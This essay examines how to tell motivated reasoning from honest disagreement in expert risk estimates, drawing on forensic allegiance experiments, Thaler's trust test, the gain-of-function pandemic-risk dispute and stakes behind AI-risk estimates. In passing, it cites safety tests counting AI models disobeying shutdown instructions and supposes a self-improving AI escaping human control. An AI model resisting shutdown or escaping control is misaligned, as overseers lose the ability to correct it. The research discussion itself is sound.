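Researchers can use experiments to tell motivated reasoning apart from honest disagreement, but they can almost never do so from estimates alone, because two people who want only the truth can study the same evidence and end up further apart than they began. These experiments create situations in which honest reasoners should agree, so any remaining difference points to what people want. In one experiment, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists gave the same offenders higher risk scores when they believed they were working for the prosecution than when they believed they were working for the defence.

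### How people reach the conclusions they want

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, points out that people may want their reasoning to reach an accurate conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, or a particular conclusion. She calls both motivated reasoning, but someone who accuses an expert of it nearly always means that the expert wanted a particular conclusion.

According to Kunda, people adopt the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Their wishes influence which memories and rules of thumb come to mind as they build it. A student who wants to believe she will do well may recall more of her successes than her failures and work out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she could have argued the opposite equally well. Kunda says such people have an "illusion of objectivity".

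An engineer who wants a technology to be safe might similarly recall the faults that colleagues fixed in time, while a campaigner against it recalls the near-misses. Everything they remember may be true, so checking their facts wouldn't expose the bias. Kunda's account also suggests that wishes have most influence where the evidence is thin, because a respectable case for either side is then easier to build. This is a reason to take motivated reasoning seriously in estimates of catastrophes that have never happened.

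Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the person believes the answer, and from selection because it affects how people reason rather than who is in the group. It differs from ordinary error because it depends on what the person wants. With the same evidence, they would have reached a different conclusion had they wanted a different one to be true. Nobody can observe that directly, which is why motivated reasoning has been so hard to study.

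### Why people with the same evidence can stay apart

Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 20%. Both learn of a finding that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so both should multiply their odds by three. The first person's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. The second person's go from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. The table continues the example with further independent findings of the same strength.

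| Findings so far | Person who started at 1% | Person who started at 20% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| 1 | 3% | 43% | 40 |
| 3 | 21% | 87% | 66 |
| 5 | 71% | 98% | 27 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 99.9% | 1 |

Neither of these two people has made a mistake, and with enough evidence they will agree. But their probabilities move further apart over the first three findings, so someone who stopped watching there might conclude that at least one of them was twisting the evidence. Log-odds give a fairer picture because each finding adds 1.1 to both people's log-odds, so the gap between them stays at 3.2 in every row.

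Even with log-odds, it's hard to tell whether motivated reasoning is behind a real dispute. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, the concerned group's median fell a little while the sceptics' rose a little. Two groups that learned the same new things and gave them the same weight would have moved in the same direction. But each side had probably heard most of its own arguments before and learned more from the other side's arguments, so honest reasoners could also have moved in opposite directions.

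People may also disagree about which sources to trust. Suppose both people think there is a 50% chance that a certain institute is perfectly reliable and a 50% chance that it announces danger whatever it finds. The institute then announces danger. The person who started at 1% should now think there is only a 1% chance that the institute is reliable, because a reliable institute would very probably have announced that all was well. The person who started at 20% should put that chance at 17%. They trusted the institute equally before the announcement, and they now have good reason to trust it to very different degrees. They will give its next publication different weights, and an observer may well think one of them is dismissing inconvenient evidence.

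The same difficulty affects research on climate opinion in the United States, where Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to believe that human activity is a main cause of climate change. A popular explanation is that people reject information that contradicts what they already believe. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) reviews the research and argues that the findings fit another theory equally well, in which people try to be accurate but differ in what evidence they consider credible.

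Kunda recalls that critics raised this objection in the 1970s against the whole body of research on motivated reasoning, showing that prior beliefs could explain every result. For example, someone who takes credit for a success and blames bad luck for a failure may be flattering themselves, or may have expected to succeed. Some theorists concluded that experiments of that kind could never show which explanation was right.

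### Giving people a side at random

A researcher can separate the effect of having a stake from that of prior beliefs by randomly assigning people a stake in one answer or the other. The two groups should start with the same views on average, so if their conclusions differ, the difference must come from the side they were assigned.

In court, prosecution experts tend to rate offenders as more dangerous than defence experts do. In *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, the psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini (2014) explain that lawyers may choose experts whose views already suit their side, or that experts may come to favour whichever side hires them.

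To find out, they and their colleagues offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score case files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people signed up and 108 returned. Each spent about 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half the defence. They then scored three or four files at $100 each. Everyone had the same files, and only four participants guessed that the case was fictional.

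One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), requires a lot of judgement, for example about whether an offender is "glib". On the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from unbiased experts.

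Murrie and Boccaccini also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. According to Pacific Standard, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, although ordinary variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. A gap that large can matter because evaluators usually regard a score of 30 or more as the danger zone.

The other tool, the Static-99R, left less room for bias because it relies mainly on facts such as an offender's age and criminal record. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that the difference between the two sides was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. Estimating the chance of human extinction requires far more judgement than scoring either tool, so a stake in the answer could plausibly affect the estimate at least as much.

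The experts seemed unaware of their own bias. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to it, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. The size of the bias was unrelated to experience, specialty or attitudes to sex offenders. A respondent's assurance that they are impartial is therefore weak evidence, even if it is sincere.

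The experiment shows that taking a side changed the scores, but it can't show that all of the change was unconscious. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the lawyer hinted at more paid work, so some experts may have deliberately given the client what it wanted. He also made slightly slanted remarks, such as telling the defence's experts that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and some experts may have taken these as information.

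The experiment also cannot show which side was biased, because nobody scored the files for a neutral client. Another experiment, by the law professor Dan Simon, included a neutral group. Participants investigated an accusation against a student, and those who worked for the prosecution were considerably more likely to believe him guilty than those who worked for the other side. According to the USC Gould School of Law, neutral investigators gave answers in between, which suggests that both adversarial roles shifted people's judgments.

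Such an effect can arise quickly. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020), Spamann randomly assigned law students to represent one side of a legal argument in class, and within 40 minutes their predictions were substantially biased towards that side. The bias did not shrink when they were reminded that prediction requires a more neutral perspective than advocacy. Some of it may have come from knowing their own side's arguments better, as real advocates also would. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of psychological research on legal roles, concludes that taking an adversarial role skews both people's interpretation of the evidence and their final judgement.

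Random assignment also gives a rough idea of how much selection adds. In one set of real court cases, prosecution experts' PCL-R scores were 7 points higher on average than defence experts', compared with 3 points in the experiment. The other 4 points may come from lawyers choosing sympathetic experts, from differences between the offenders, or from the stronger loyalty an expert develops over months of work on a case. If selection accounts for all 4 points, its effect is about as large as that of allegiance.

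These figures may not carry over to anonymous surveys about AI, because the researchers who answer them have no client. But someone who has argued a position in public for ten years has been on one side for much longer than 40 minutes, and might be more biased as a result.

### A message that should not affect trust

Random assignment can show that a new stake changes people's judgement, but many people already have commitments that a researcher can't assign. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, devised a test for motivated reasoning that works with these existing commitments. Participants first answer a factual question with their median estimate, the number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then see a message saying either that the true answer is higher or that it is lower. The message comes at random from one of two sources, one always right and the other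 always wrong, and participants judge how likely it is that theirs came from the accurate one.

In one question, participants read that the US murder rate was 54 per million people in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president, and estimated the rate for 2016. Suppose a participant answers 60, meaning that she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. She then has no reason to trust a message that the figure is lower any more or less than a message that it is higher. But if she is a Democrat who would like violent crime to have fallen under Obama, she may trust the first message more.

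The reasoning is easier to see in log-odds. Call the accurate source A and the inaccurate one B. Thaler's model is

log-odds that the message came from A = log-odds before the message + ln(chance that A would send it ÷ chance that B would send it) + φ × (appeal of the message being true − appeal of its being false)

For someone who has given their true median, A and B are each 50% likely to send either message, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. An unmotivated reasoner, whose φ is also zero, therefore doesn't change their mind about the source. A motivated reasoner has a positive φ and trusts welcome messages more. Differences in prior beliefs can't explain this result, because the ratio is 1 whatever the person believed beforehand. The problem with the imaginary institute can't arise either, because neither message is more surprising than the other.

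Thaler ran the test online with 987 Americans who passed attention checks. Those who preferred one of the two main parties thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be accurate than messages that didn't. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The effect was larger among strong partisans and was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics. He found evidence of motivated reasoning on several topics, including climate change. He repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

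Participants also trusted the inaccurate source more than the accurate one on political questions, by 6 percentage points. If someone's guess is too high because they want the answer to be high, the true message will be that the answer is lower, and the false one that it is higher still. So people whose past reasoning has caused errors are especially inclined to reject the correction.

Thaler considered several explanations other than motivated reasoning. Participants might have stated a preference for their party's message without believing it. But when he let half of them revise their original answers, they more often revised them in the direction that suited their party, which they had no reason to do if their first answers had already expressed their loyalty. They might also have thought longer about unwelcome messages and found reasons to doubt them, but they spent about 15 seconds on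 both welcome and unwelcome messages. Finally, the second screen might have made people think again and reach an answer closer to their party's position whichever message they saw. Thaler accepts that this would be difficult to separate from motivated reasoning.

A 9-point difference in trust can add up over many reports, enough to matter even in disputes where one side's estimate is many times the other's. Average trust was roughly 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones, which differ by a factor of about 1.45 in odds. If two people start with the same estimate of the probability of a catastrophe and read a series of ambiguous reports with this much bias in opposite directions, their estimates could be as far apart as 1% and 20% after about nine reports. This assumes that the bias applies anew to each report and that no clear evidence arrives to correct it, but clear evidence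 about human extinction is rare.

### Does fear of a catastrophe create a motive?

A follow-up experiment casts doubt on the common suggestion that the prospect of catastrophe is itself a source of bias because nobody wants to believe that the world is in danger. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) used the same method with questions where one answer was plainly happier than the other, such as how many children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. The table compares the results with those for politics and for participants' own performance on the quiz. The standard error shows how precisely Thaler measured each effect.

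| What the welcome message suggested | Extra trust, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent's party is right (first experiment) | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| The respondent's party is right (follow-up) | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| The respondent did better than expected (follow-up) | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| The world is a better place (follow-up) | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Thaler found that people trusted good news about the world no more than bad news, even though most participants in a separate survey expected the good news to make people happier. Thaler also checked whether opposite biases among optimists and pessimists had cancelled out, but neither participants with gloomy first guesses nor those with cheerful ones put more trust in messages that matched their outlook.

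For estimates of catastrophic risk, this suggests looking first at people's identities and reputations. A researcher who has spent years warning of a disaster presumably doesn't want it to happen, but may want to have been right to worry. A colleague who has called the warnings absurd has a similar interest in the opposite conclusion. (Whether either interest shows in actual estimates, and what money adds to it, is the subject of the next section.)

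The experiment may still understate the influence of fear. Its questions were about other people's misfortunes, whereas a global catastrophe would also kill respondents and their children. Thaler notes that other studies have found that people are too optimistic about their own futures.

### Paying people to be accurate

Another test is to pay a random half of the respondents for accurate answers. If the gap between two camps is smaller in the paid half, some of it came from people who were exaggerating for effect or not trying very hard. If the gap is the same, respondents probably believe what they say, but they may still have reached those beliefs through motivated reasoning.

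The evidence on whether wanting to be accurate reduces bias is mixed. Kunda describes several experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. In other experiments, incentives or instructions to be accurate did not remove the bias. She argues that wanting to be accurate can help only if people know a better way to reason and recognise that it is better. In one experiment, participants who expected to justify their judgements made worse ones, because they thought harder about irrelevant details and gave them more weight.

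In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook explicitly asked some participants to form an accurate opinion in an experiment on support for an energy law. They found that partisan reasoning depended partly on whether people had received this request. This is more encouraging than the result for the law students, for whom a reminder made no difference, though the students had already taken a side when they were asked to predict.

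Timing may explain some of these differences. In two of the experiments Kunda reviews, a motive to be accurate reduced bias only when people had it before they saw the evidence, and not when they were given it between seeing the evidence and making their judgement. Specialists in catastrophic risk have usually read about the subject for years before a surveyor offers them a prize, so the prize may come too late to reduce their bias.

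Thaler paid his participants too. Accurate answers raised their chance of winning a $10 bonus, but the 9-point gap still appeared. Since he paid everyone, his experiment can't show how much larger the gap would have been without payment. The payments were also a weak deterrent, because he scored trust in the messages with a quadratic rule, like the Brier score, under which small departures from what a person really believes barely lower the expected score. Someone who privately thought a message was 57% likely to be accurate but reported 62% would expect to lose only a quarter of a point out of 100.

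The same weakness affects payments for estimates of rare events. A person who believes the chance of a disaster is 1% and reports 5% should expect a Brier score only 0.0016 worse. Only a very large prize would make that difference matter to someone with a reputation at stake. Prizes for predicting other participants' answers, like those in the 2022 tournament, don't solve the problem, because someone could win one and still be just as biased about the risk.

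### Testing people who estimate catastrophic risk

The experiments above tested forensic experts, law students and members of the public. The surveys and tournaments that produced the best-known estimates of catastrophic risk were not designed to isolate motivated reasoning. For example, Karger and colleagues suggested that participants in the 2022 tournament had looked for confirming evidence, but they based this only on patterns in the forecasts.

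Researchers could assign stakes at random. They could give risk analysts the same file on an unfamiliar technology, tell half of them that the developer had commissioned the assessment and the other half that a group opposed to the technology had, and compare the estimates. This would show whether such analysts can be influenced, but not whether their published estimates are biased, because those depend on commitments that nobody assigned. The experiment would also require deceiving professionals who talk to each other, and Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that after his experiment "nobody's going to believe" him again.

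Thaler's method seems more promising, because he designed it for people with existing commitments and it works with almost any factual question that has a numerical answer. It can't be used on the probability of extinction, because nobody knows the right answer and so no source could be reliably true or false. The surveyor would need questions that bear on the risk and already have answers, such as the percentage of trials in a particular safety test in which an AI model disobeyed an instruction to shut down, the number of false alarms recorded in a newly opened military archive, or the number of laboratory infections a regulator counted last year.

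The respondents must not know the answers, but specialists may already know them. A surveyor could solve this by asking shortly before the results come out. On some questions a high number should be reassuring, so that a general habit of trusting messages that the answer is higher isn't mistaken for bias. Other questions should be neutral, for comparison. If commitment biases people's reasoning, those who have publicly warned of a danger should put more trust in messages that make it look worse, and the reverse should hold for those who have publicly dismissed it.

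Such a study would not need to be large. If specialists' answers varied about as much as those of Thaler's participants, a surveyor could measure the average bias with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points by asking 100 people ten questions each. A bias of 9 points would then be easy to detect. Even the 29 AI specialists who answered the tournament's extinction question would have been enough to detect a bias that size, though not to measure it well.

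For a single person who answered ten questions, however, the standard error would be about 17 points. The test could therefore show that a group of advocates tends to favour welcome news, but not which of them do. The test also depends on guessing correctly what people want. If half the specialists who warn of a disaster hoped to be proved right and the other half hoped to be wrong, their biases would cancel out and the group would look impartial.

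## Who gains from a high or a low estimate, and does it show?

People's estimates of a risk often suit their interests, but that doesn't prove that self-interest produced them. In 2014 and 2015, two scientists who wanted to halt a type of virus research calculated the chance that it would cause a pandemic, and so did a scientist who conducted such research. Both sides used the same accident records, but their results differed by a factor of about 40 million. Both published their calculations, so we can see which assumptions account for the difference.

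### A factor of 40 million

The research involved potential pandemic pathogens, microbes that could spread around the world and kill many people if they escaped. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued against work meant to create new ones. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, they put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year of work in one laboratory. They multiplied the chance that a worker becomes infected, about 0.2% per laboratory per year, by the chance that the infection spreads out of control, 5% to 60%.

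In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) adjusted both numbers for his own facility in Rotterdam and concluded that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. He disclosed that the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health funded his work and that he was an inventor on a related patent. The table shows how he reduced the risk.

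| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| Only ten people work in the facility | 3.4 |
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | 4 |
| The facility takes stricter precautions than most | 10 |
| Workers are vaccinated | 2.9 |
| Workers get antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Vaccination and drugs make an infected worker less contagious | 100 |
| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 |
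| The virus spreads less easily than pandemic flu | 2 |

These reductions multiply to about 40 million. Three of them, a 10 and two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000, and none of the three is a direct measurement. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew the exact effect of the precautions and assumed it was at least tenfold. He reasoned that a quarantined worker would meet one person or nobody instead of about 100 people.

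In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less contagious, not 100 times. They also objected that many workers in the accident records already had such protection, so Fouchier had counted part of the benefit twice.

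Although the records contain no viral infections, they are also compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15% per laboratory-year, not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years, and if the true rate were three infections in that time, there would still be a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing none.

Multiplying the reductions also assumes that each would still work if the others failed, but drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. In Fouchier's calculation, lower contagiousness and quarantine together cut the risk of spread by a factor of 10,000. If one infection in ten went unnoticed and neither reduction applied to it, the two reductions would cut the average risk only about tenfold, however well they worked in the other nine.

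The choice of records changed the starting estimate by a factor of about 700, before any adjustment for precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred data from one US research institute, where three infections implied about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. Fouchier had started from less than 1 in 70,000.

In a further reply in April 2015, Fouchier accepted that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that some of the viruses had no readily available vaccine, and that safety measures can't rule out deliberate misuse. He was answering Klotz (2015), who had kept Fouchier's infection rate but assumed that each infection had a 10% chance of starting a pandemic. For 30 laboratories over ten years, Klotz put the chance of a pandemic at 3 in 100,000, more than 3,000 times what Fouchier's own figures imply. Fouchier objected that only a handful of laboratories did such work and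 that Klotz had given no reason for rejecting his lower estimate of the chance of spread.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later made a separate assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives its result as 0.002% to 0.1% a year for accidents in all such research in the United States. If ten laboratories did the work, the risk from each would be 0.0002% to 0.01% a year. The top of this range just reaches the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but its lower end is more than 60,000 times Fouchier's figure.

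Compared with Gryphon's assessment, both sides erred toward their own position, Fouchier by much more. Their stakes in the outcome could have caused this, but so could honest differences in what each side had in mind. Fouchier knew his facility's precautions well and was answering an estimate based on other laboratories, so most of the corrections that occurred to him would lower it. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should give some credit for extra precautions. They had no such research of their own to protect, but a low estimate would have undermined their public call for a moratorium.

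### Toxicologists and their employers

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues surveyed toxicologists, whose views of chemical risk varied with whether they worked in regulation, industry or academia, according to *Advancing the One Health Framework in EU Plant Protection Product Regulation*. The toxicologists disagreed even about a basic principle of their field. When asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain to cause cancer in humans, 41% agreed and 58% disagreed.

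These toxicologists were not randomly assigned to their employers. Someone who thinks most chemicals are safe may prefer to work for a manufacturer, and a manufacturer may prefer to hire them. People in different jobs also see different evidence. A company toxicologist may know of many unpublished tests that found no harm, while a regulator mostly hears about products that caused trouble. The survey therefore resembles the comparison of experts in real court cases, where the side that hired them probably explained only part of the gap.

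Views also varied with gender and general outlook, which an employer's money can't easily explain. If industry and academia employ different mixes of people, some of the apparent effect of the employer may come from differences in gender and outlook. Researchers could learn more by questioning the same toxicologists before and after they change jobs. If their opinions changed after the move, that would suggest something about the new job had influenced them, although researchers would still have to separate loyalty from new information.

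### What people could gain from estimates of AI risk

In AI, most groups have reasons to prefer a low estimate and reasons to prefer a high one.

| Group | Possible gain from a low estimate | Possible gain from a high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff who own shares | Fewer rules and delays | Publicity for a powerful product, or rules that keep out smaller rivals |
| AI safety researchers | Acceptance by sceptical colleagues | Funding, standing and the satisfaction of having been right |
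| Academic AI researchers | Freedom from regulation | Grants for safety research |
| Public critics of AI companies | More attention to the harm AI does today | An audience, book deals and campaigning jobs |

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that AI insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports another suspicion that the biggest companies want regulation because it would make it harder for new competitors to emerge.

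In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all such stories "clearly false". He points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and some before they worked in AI. Shares they didn't yet own can't have produced the original belief, although owning them later could make it harder to give up.

Alexander also argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, citing AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which over half the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. The 2023 survey partly supports him, since industry and academic respondents both gave a median of 5%. But both surveys included few staff from the leading companies. The general question also set no deadline, so a professor who answers 10% may be much less alarmed than a company researcher who expects that much risk within ten years.

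The heads of AI companies disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25% and Elon Musk has put it at about 20%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. All three could profit from AI, so a financial stake alone doesn't predict whether someone will give a high or low estimate.

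Estimates also differed by employer in Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents who named MIRI as their employer gave a median probability of 70% that the future will be drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended. The median for those who named OpenAI was 26%. One would expect this difference from their stakes, since MIRI exists to warn of the danger and OpenAI sells AI. But only five people named MIRI, and someone who thought the risk was 70% would probably rather work there than at OpenAI anyway.

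### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In posts quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

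Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right about this. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces another post in which he called the risk from present models low. He worried that AI would improve itself until it was far more capable than people.

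Other researchers supported the warning. Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

Several sceptics answered the claims without questioning anyone's motives. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, defended Coxon against personal attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepted that three years at OpenAI and Anthropic qualified Coxon to describe how people there think, but said that other parts of the warning were speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. In a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers,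 With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he added that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon.

A CNN report carried by Scripps News quotes three more sceptics. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said an AI would face many physical and legal obstacles to making a weapon. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, said very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the exact method hardly matters, because a self-improving AI would find strategies people can't imagine.

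Soares has a point, since one can expect to lose to a much stronger opponent without knowing how. But he assumes that a much stronger AI will exist and will act against people, which is part of what Khlaaf and Xing want him to show. Whether these arguments are sound doesn't depend on what Soares, Khlaaf or Xing stands to gain.

### A statement against interest

In law, a statement against interest is one that harms the person who makes it. Courts sometimes admit such statements when they would exclude other hearsay, because people seldom harm themselves by saying something they don't believe.

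Coxon's resignation partly fits this description. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, which makes it hard to believe he was advertising Anthropic for money. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which would gain value if warnings advertise AI and lose value if they lead to strict regulation. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it says this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

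Hubinger's statement is harder to classify. He embarrassed his employer, and to some extent himself, by saying that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. But his own work also becomes more important if the danger is greater.

Whether either statement was against interest depends largely on how such warnings affect the companies. Jacobin argues that they haven't hurt business. Big Technology argues that they are terrible marketing, because politicians have used them to call for pauses just as the companies prepare to sell shares to the public. The companies' growth can't settle this, since nobody knows how fast they would have grown without the warnings.

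A simple model shows how much more weight a statement deserves when it really is against the speaker's interest. Suppose an informed adviser with no stake calls a danger serious 80% of the time when it is serious and 20% of the time when it isn't. Hearing "serious" from this adviser should multiply a listener's odds that the danger is serious by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Another adviser is equally well informed but gains from alarm, and half the time says "serious" regardless of the evidence. The chance of hearing "serious" is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it isn't, so hearing it should raise the odds that the danger is serious by a factor of only 1.5. But if this adviser says "not serious", the stake can't be the reason. The chance of hearing that is 0.1 if the danger is serious and 0.4 if it isn't, so the odds should fall by a factor of 4, as they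 would for an adviser with no stake.

The table shows the probability a listener should reach after starting at 10%. In the last row, the stake also overrides the evidence half the time but is equally likely to favour either answer.

| Adviser | After hearing "serious" | After hearing "not serious" |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 31% | 2.7% |
| Gains from alarm | 14% | 2.7% |
| Gains from reassurance | 31% | 6.9% |
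| Has a stake that could favour either answer | 17% | 5.6% |

A statement against interest therefore deserves the full weight of an informed opinion, but no more. Coxon gave up his shares, which is good evidence that he believes his warning but doesn't show that he can predict the future of AI better than the colleagues who stayed. Their decision to stay is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because they have salaries and shares to lose.

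Publicity makes the comparison more lopsided. Coxon's post had over 115 million views within about a day, according to Mills. An employee who considered the same evidence and decided to stay would have had little to announce.

### What people say in public

Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control' AI fears* quotes the same claim. If he is right, public estimates from AI companies are lower than what insiders believe.

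Some researchers have noticed the same tendency in themselves. In the discussion of Bensinger's survey, one recalled two conversations with people who seemed likely to find high probabilities off-putting, and realised only afterwards that they had given unusually low numbers. Bensinger suggested that this happens because someone who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds like a careful scientist, while someone who calls it large sounds like a crank.

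These observations all suggest that people understate the risk in public, but there are few of them, and most come from people worried about AI. A researcher known for dismissing the danger might hesitate to admit to a private estimate of 5%. A campaigner speaking to possible donors might be tempted to round up.

Surveys don't settle whether publicity lowers estimates. If it does, anonymous surveys should produce higher ones. Bensinger's did, with a median of 30%, but Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey of much the same community had a median of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their question covered more causes, including deliberate misuse, so it should if anything have produced a higher number. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the other, which may explain part of the gap. A surveyor could test the effect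 of publicity directly by telling a random half of respondents that their names will appear beside their answers.

People can also slant an estimate without lying. Scribner quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who put the risk at 10–20%, as saying that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Someone who finds anything from 5% to 30% plausible can honestly offer 5% to a sceptical audience and 30% to a worried one.

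Reporters can change an estimate too. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which runs to 2036. The L.A. Times article gives that period correctly, but the summary at the top puts the risk at more than 10% "this decade", which would leave only about four years.

### When a motive should count

An expert's motive can give readers a reason to rely less on that expert, which matters most when they can't check the reasoning themselves. It can't refute the estimate, because Fouchier's funding has no effect on whether quarantine stops a virus, and Coxon's OpenAI shares have no effect on whether people will lose control of AI.

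Readers can check much of the pathogen dispute for themselves. The objection that drugs and quarantine both depend on noticing an exposure is sound whoever makes it. Fouchier's motive matters more for the factor of 10, because it favoured his own research and readers have little besides his judgement to support it. A bare percentage for extinction by AI depends entirely on judgement, so an expert's stake in the answer is a better reason for caution there than in the pathogen dispute.

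A reader who gives an estimate less weight should stay closer to what they believed before, rather than move toward the opposite view. Someone who thought the risk from AI was 3% and decides to ignore Hubinger completely should still think it is 3%. Readers who discount Hubinger because his work depends on the danger should also discount academics who reject the danger and would dislike regulation of their field.

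Critics who say that AI companies play the risk down to avoid regulation and play it up to advertise their products may be right about both. But if they would have blamed self-interest whatever number Hubinger gave, they can't use his interests to judge whether "more than 10%" is too high or too low.

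## How should respondents be chosen when the specialists are also advocates?

Surveyors should usually keep specialists who are also advocates, but use them mainly for their arguments and leave the final estimate to people who haven't taken a side. Excluding advocates altogether also biases the result. Suppose 30 of 100 specialists conclude from the evidence that a risk is 20% and the other 70 conclude that it is 2%, so the mean estimate is 7.4%. If half of the worried specialists and a tenth of the others have spoken out in public, excluding them lowers the mean to 5.5%.

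Inviting equal numbers from each side isn't neutral either. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, the two camps' starting medians were 25% and 0.1%. A panel split evenly between people giving those two estimates would average about 12.5%, however strong the evidence for either side was.

### Separating those who argue from those who judge

Engineers need to know how likely a strong earthquake is at the site of a nuclear plant. Where few earthquakes are on record, they depend on experts who often favour rival models. In the 1980s, two large American studies of this hazard, by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, disagreed. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) then set out guidelines for using experts in such studies. Engineers call the procedure SSHAC, after the initials of the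 committee that wrote it, and Ake, Munson and colleagues have since updated it.

The procedure gives experts different roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, and nobody expects them to be neutral. An evaluator has to judge all the models and decide how much weight each deserves.

In the earlier example with estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%, the person at 90% raised the mean to 19.6%. Under SSHAC, that person would have to present the reasoning behind the estimate. If the evaluators then gave it a weight of 5% and divided the rest equally among the other four, the combined estimate would be 6.4%. Readers could ask the evaluators why they chose 5%, whereas an ordinary average gives the estimate a weight of one-fifth only because five people replied.

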